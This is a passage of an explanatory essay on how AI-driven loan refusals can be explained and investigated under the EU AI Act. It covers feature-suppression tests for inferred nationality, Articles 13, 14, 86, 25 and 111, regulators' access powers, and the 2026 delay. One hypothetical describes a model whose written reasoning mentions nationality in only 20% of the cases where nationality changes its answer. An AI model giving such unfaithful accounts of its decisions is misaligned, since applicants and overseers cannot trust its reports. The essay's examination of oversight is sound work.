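An official can test the effect of a stated nationality by changing it in the applications. Internal evidence becomes useful when the model infers something the applications do not state. It might infer an applicant's nationality from her name, place of birth and previous addresses, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku inferred Texas from Dallas. Changing one of these details might not change the inference, and changing all of them would produce a different application. The official could instead suppress the model's internal features for that nationality and see whether a refusal became an approval. She would also need to suppress some unrelated features equally strongly, to check whether any disturbance of that size changes the decision.

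If changing the features for nationality reversed the refusal in many similar cases, and changing other features did not, that would be strong evidence of discrimination. Finding that the nationality features had no such effect would be much weaker evidence against discrimination, because the model may represent nationality in features that nobody has identified, or use it only to direct attention.

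The official should not rely on a finished diagram from the bank. The people who draw it choose which nodes to keep and how to group and label them. A feature labelled "financial stability" might respond mainly to certain neighbourhoods. She would need the exact prompt, the version of the model that made the decision, the replacement model, and specialists who could repeat the tests.

The applicant could not check a diagram either. The most useful explanation for her would be a sentence or two from someone who had done these tests, for example that the model had inferred her nationality and that removing the inference reversed the refusal. She would have to take this on trust but could use it to contest the decision.

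Getting access to the model's parameters may be the hardest part. A bank that rents a language model from another company sends it applications and gets text back, but doesn't have the parameters. The bank therefore couldn't trace a refusal, and the official would need help from the company that made the model.

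## What the AI Act lets affected people and regulators obtain

A bank that rents a language model may need its supplier's help to explain a refusal, and the EU's AI Act determines how much help it can demand. The Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as a company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is a company that uses the system under its own authority.

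Suppose the applicant's bank buys a scoring network from a software company. The network gives her 16 points, and a loan officer refuses the loan after seeing the score. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

These duties probably would not apply to the lender's formula. The Act's definition requires an AI system to infer how to generate its outputs, and the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. A bank that replaces such a formula with a network therefore takes on transparency duties that did not apply to the formula, even though the formula was more transparent.

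### Three articles and one refusal

*Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

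A bank can interpret an output without knowing the reasons for it. If, according to the instructions, one in eight applicants with a score between 10 and 20 will default, the loan officer knows what a score of 16 means and can use it sensibly. But she still doesn't know whether the missed payment or the cash withdrawals lowered the score.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and overrule it. Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. Meeting these requirements may not protect the applicant, because in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, bankers and recruiters had the authority to reject discriminatory advice but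 often followed it.

Only Article 86 gives the applicant herself a right. She can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision-making procedure, and of the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

| | Article 13 | Article 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Provider | Provider (Article 26 adds duties for the deployer) | Deployer |
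| Who benefits | Deployer | The person overseeing the system | The person affected |
| Trigger | The system is high-risk | The system is high-risk | A decision based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Limits and exceptions | Details on explaining outputs only "where applicable" | Measures in proportion to the risk | Critical infrastructure; exceptions in EU or national law; cases where other EU law already gives the right |
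| Start for credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 on paper, but open to dispute |

The applicant does not have to prove that the refusal harmed her fundamental rights, because the article refers to an impact that she considers adverse. A suspicion of discrimination should therefore be enough.

The content of her explanation is less certain. The bank might write that its officer relied mainly on a credit score, and that her 16 points were below the minimum of 30. This would describe the system's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but not why she scored 16. A court could hold that such a letter is not "meaningful", especially if it follows the Court of Justice's reading of that word in the GDPR. On the four-step scale of de Streel and colleagues, however, "main elements" seems closest to the weakest duty, which is to name the main features.

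### How Article 86 differs from the GDPR right

The GDPR right to an explanation concerns fully automated decisions. The main advantage of Article 86 of the AI Act is that it also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output, so a loan applicant still has the right when a loan officer makes the decision. If the bank's software refused her without an officer, she would use the GDPR instead, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

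Article 86 is narrower than the GDPR in other respects. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, whereas the GDPR has no such list. A patient whose doctor relies on an AI system in a medical device may have no claim under Article 86, because the Act usually classifies such devices as high-risk under Annex I.

Article 86 may also be hard to apply to credit scores, because it refers to a decision "taken by the deployer". If a credit agency runs the system and sells only the score, the agency may be the deployer while a phone company makes the decision. Each could then tell a refused customer that the article does not apply to it. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in the GDPR in the SCHUFA case, but it is unclear whether it would do the same for Article 86.

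Enforcement is also uncertain. The Act's main list of breaches with EU-wide maximum fines omits Article 86, so an applicant depends largely on national penalties, a complaint to an authority or a lawsuit. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, has a chapter on enforcing the article, including private-law claims by the person affected.

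### Nothing requires a faithful explanation

None of the three articles names a method such as SHAP or counterfactual explanations, and none requires a test of whether an explanation is faithful. Article 14 refers to whatever interpretation tools are available. Article 13 requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but this applies to information about the system in general. Article 86 requires explanations of individual decisions to be "clear and meaningful" but does not include the word "correct".

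A court would probably not accept a false explanation as meaningful. But a loan applicant would first have to find out that it was false, and the Act gives her no access to the model. A bank could send her SHAP values without checking whether they predict what would happen if her circumstances changed.

Legislators have good reasons not to prescribe explanation methods. If they had required heat maps in 2018, the requirement would have remained in force after much of the confidence in heat maps was lost. A law could instead require providers to show that their explanations predict what the model does when someone changes the inputs named in the explanations, and let providers choose the method.

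Such a requirement could still come through technical standards. The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act. A standard on transparency could settle in practice whether a list of plus and minus signs is enough for a loan officer. But these standards are late, and their absence became a main reason for postponing the duties they were meant to clarify.

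Guidelines from the European Commission are a second possibility. The Act calls for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include rules on transparency and oversight, and since July 2026 also on deployers' duties under Article 26. It does not call for guidelines on Article 86. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advises companies to study the Commission's draft guidance on classifying high-risk systems. That guidance affects who can ask for an explanation more than what the explanation must contain.

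### Help from the company that made the model

A bank that builds its own credit system on a rented language model is the provider of that system, and it needs information that only the model's maker has. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the bank needs to comply with the Act. The duty covers what is necessary "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art", which may not include access to the model's parameters. Tracing a credit refusal through the model's internal workings is still experimental, so the maker could argue that Article 25 does not require access for that purpose.

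If the bank instead turns a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, into a tool for judging loan applications, the bank becomes the provider of a new high-risk system. The original provider must then give the bank technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow targeted access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a line in the terms of use may be enough. Trade secrets also remain protected, as the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

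### What an official can obtain

An official who investigates the refusal has much stronger powers than the applicant. For banks, the responsible authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Once the high-risk duties apply, it can ask for several kinds of evidence:

| Material | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The system's general logic, main design choices and test results | Why this applicant got 16 points |
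| Logs | What the system did and when | Possibly the data it used in her case |
| Training and test data | Gaps, errors and patterns the network could have learned | Whether the network learned them |
| Source code | How the software prepares data and runs the network | What the learned parameters do |
| Tests on the system | How the score changes when her data change | The mechanism behind the change |

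The provider writes the technical documentation to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider may truthfully state that the network uses 291 features, does not take nationality as an input and performs well on past customers, but none of this would reveal that the network had inferred the applicant's nationality from her previous addresses. Smaller providers can use a simplified form. Since July 2026, so can "small mid-cap" companies, which Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* describes as having fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover.

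The Act requires high-risk systems to log individual events automatically, and companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Banks keep theirs with the records that financial law requires. But the Act specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the input data that led to a match. A credit system's log might record that the network produced a score of 16 at 10:42 but omit the income, address and payment history it used. Reproducing the score requires both those data and the version of the network that processed them.

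Authorities can obtain full access to a high-risk system's documentation and the data sets used to develop it, as far as they need it. To obtain source code, an authority must show that it needs the code to assess compliance with the Act's technical requirements, and that tests and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or are insufficient.

A regulator that goes to the effort of obtaining a neural network's source code may learn little about how the network behaves, because the behaviour comes from the parameters and the Act doesn't specify whether "source code" includes them.

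The most useful power is to request technical tests. A national body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can ask the supervising authority to organise them if the documents don't show whether a company broke the law. Officials could then check how changing an applicant's nationality or address affects the bank's decisions, without relying on the bank's explanations.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, did not change this testing power but changed how such bodies obtain documents. They now have to send requests under the Act to the supervising authority, which must get the documents from the company if necessary. They can still ask companies directly under any powers that other laws give them. Going through another authority may take longer, although the amendment requires that authority to act "without undue delay".

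The amendment also makes it easier to look for discrimination across many decisions. A lender checking whether its network disadvantages an ethnic group needs to know which customers belong to that group, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The new Article 4a allows deployers, as well as providers, to use sensitive data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias, though it does not require deployers to check for bias.

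### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. It can demand documents from a model's provider. It can also evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. For an evaluation, it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

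Such an evaluation could produce evidence that no bank has. For example, the Commission's experts might find that a model's written reasoning mentions nationality in only 20% of the cases where nationality changes its answer. But that finding would be about the model in general, and the Commission would still need the bank's prompt and the applicant's data to investigate why the bank refused her.

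The 2026 amendment also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the Office can order companies "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems" and to preserve data and documents. It can also fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. The Act has no equivalent EU-wide fine for misleading an applicant.

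These powers will seldom help a refused borrower, because national supervisors still oversee the systems that banks provide in connection with their financial services. They could matter for job applicants. If a company develops a general-purpose model and sells a recruitment tool based on it, the AI Office supervises that company, while a national authority supervises the separate employer that uses the tool. A rejected candidate would ask the employer for an explanation under Article 86, but the developer, which the AI Office supervises, would hold much of the evidence.

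### The new timetable

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for systems under Annex III and a year later for those under Annex I. By late 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026), implementation was "visibly off track", and on 19 November the Commission proposed a conditional delay. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The regulation setting those dates entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties had been due to start.

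| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The remaining parts of the Act that the EU did not postpone, including supervision and Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems already on the market and intended for public authorities |

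The delay is 16 months for credit scoring and a year for medical devices. It covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems, set requirements for them and give duties to providers and deployers. Supervision is in another chapter, so authorities already have powers over high-risk systems, but some of these powers are of little use for now. An official can ask for technical documentation that the software company does not yet have to write, or for logs that the bank does not yet have to keep. She also can't show that she needs the source code to check compliance, because the requirements don't yet apply.

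### Can anyone use Article 86 now?

The applicant has a simple argument that she can already use Article 86. The EU did not postpone the chapter that contains it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. Law firms' descriptions of the amendment fit this view. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) emphasises that the amendment postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the provisions the EU has not postponed apply from 2 August 2026.

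The bank can reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that credit-scoring systems are classified as high-risk under Article 6, which has been postponed. On this view, no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The law firm COBALT comes closer to the bank's position, since the obligations for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027 in its timetable, with no exception listed for Article 86.

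The applicant can answer that Annex III is not part of the postponed chapter and already lists creditworthiness. This reading is reasonable, since it is clear which systems the article covers. If the legislators had also wanted to delay the right to an explanation, they could have added it to the list of postponed provisions.

The bank has another argument that seems stronger. For high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties start, Article 111 says that "this Regulation" applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Deployers count as operators, and Article 86 is part of the regulation. Read literally, the exemption therefore covers the right to an explanation, and every credit-scoring system in use today can benefit from the exemption.

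The exemption could last well beyond 2027. According to the amendment's recitals, a provider that sells a single unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design stays the same. A bank that buys such a system in 2029 might never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Lenders retrain their models regularly, but new parameters in an old design may not count as a significant change. COBALT notes that the regulation does not define "significant change", which leaves companies uncertain.

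A court could interpret the exemption narrowly in light of its purpose. The recitals present the grace period mainly as time for providers to adapt their products, and a bank doesn't need a redesigned network to tell an applicant what part a score played in its decision. In the Vienna case, the Court of Justice also relied on purpose when it interpreted the GDPR right. But the wording of Article 111 is against the applicant, and she may well lose.

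She can still ask the bank for an explanation, since asking takes little effort and some banks will answer rather than dispute the request. But she may not know that the bank used an AI system. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about them, though the EU has postponed that duty.

If software alone made the decision, a loan applicant can rely on the GDPR, which the July regulation leaves unchanged. In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed amending the GDPR's Article 22 to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Banks could then more easily decide on loans without loan officers, and applicants would rely more often on the GDPR right and less often on Article 86 of the AI Act.

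### The dispute over the delay

The case for delay is that companies could not know how to comply. The European Union says that standards and guidance were late and that member states had not yet set up national authorities, and it argues that keeping the original date would have increased costs significantly. The argument is particularly convincing for transparency requirements. A software company that reads "sufficiently transparent" in Article 13 cannot tell whether to give loan officers a score, a list of reasons or a readable model. It might spend a year building a display of SHAP values and then discover that the standard requires something else.

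Providers also need time after the standards appear. For example, a bank that has to replace an opaque network with an additive model must train the new model, test it and check it against past decisions. COBALT advises companies to keep preparing because they cannot build a reliable compliance system overnight.

But several of the postponed duties depend less on technical standards. A bank can tell applicants that it uses an AI system, and store the data behind each decision, before anyone defines transparency. If it decides on 10,000 applications a month, the 16-month delay covers 160,000 decisions. Any records it doesn't keep now will be missing if an applicant later discovers a pattern of discrimination. The EU could have postponed only the demanding technical requirements and kept the duties to inform people and preserve evidence.

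The grace period makes the delay worse for applicants, because it gives companies an incentive to put opaque systems on the market before December 2027 and leave their design unchanged. The EU maintains that its amendments simplify the rules "without reducing the level of protection". That is hard to accept for people whom banks turn down in the meantime, although the GDPR and anti-discrimination laws still protect them.

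The delay could also benefit applicants if the standards are good, for example if they require providers to check each kind of explanation against the model's behaviour. But the amendment only calls for the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, not for them to test whether explanations are faithful.
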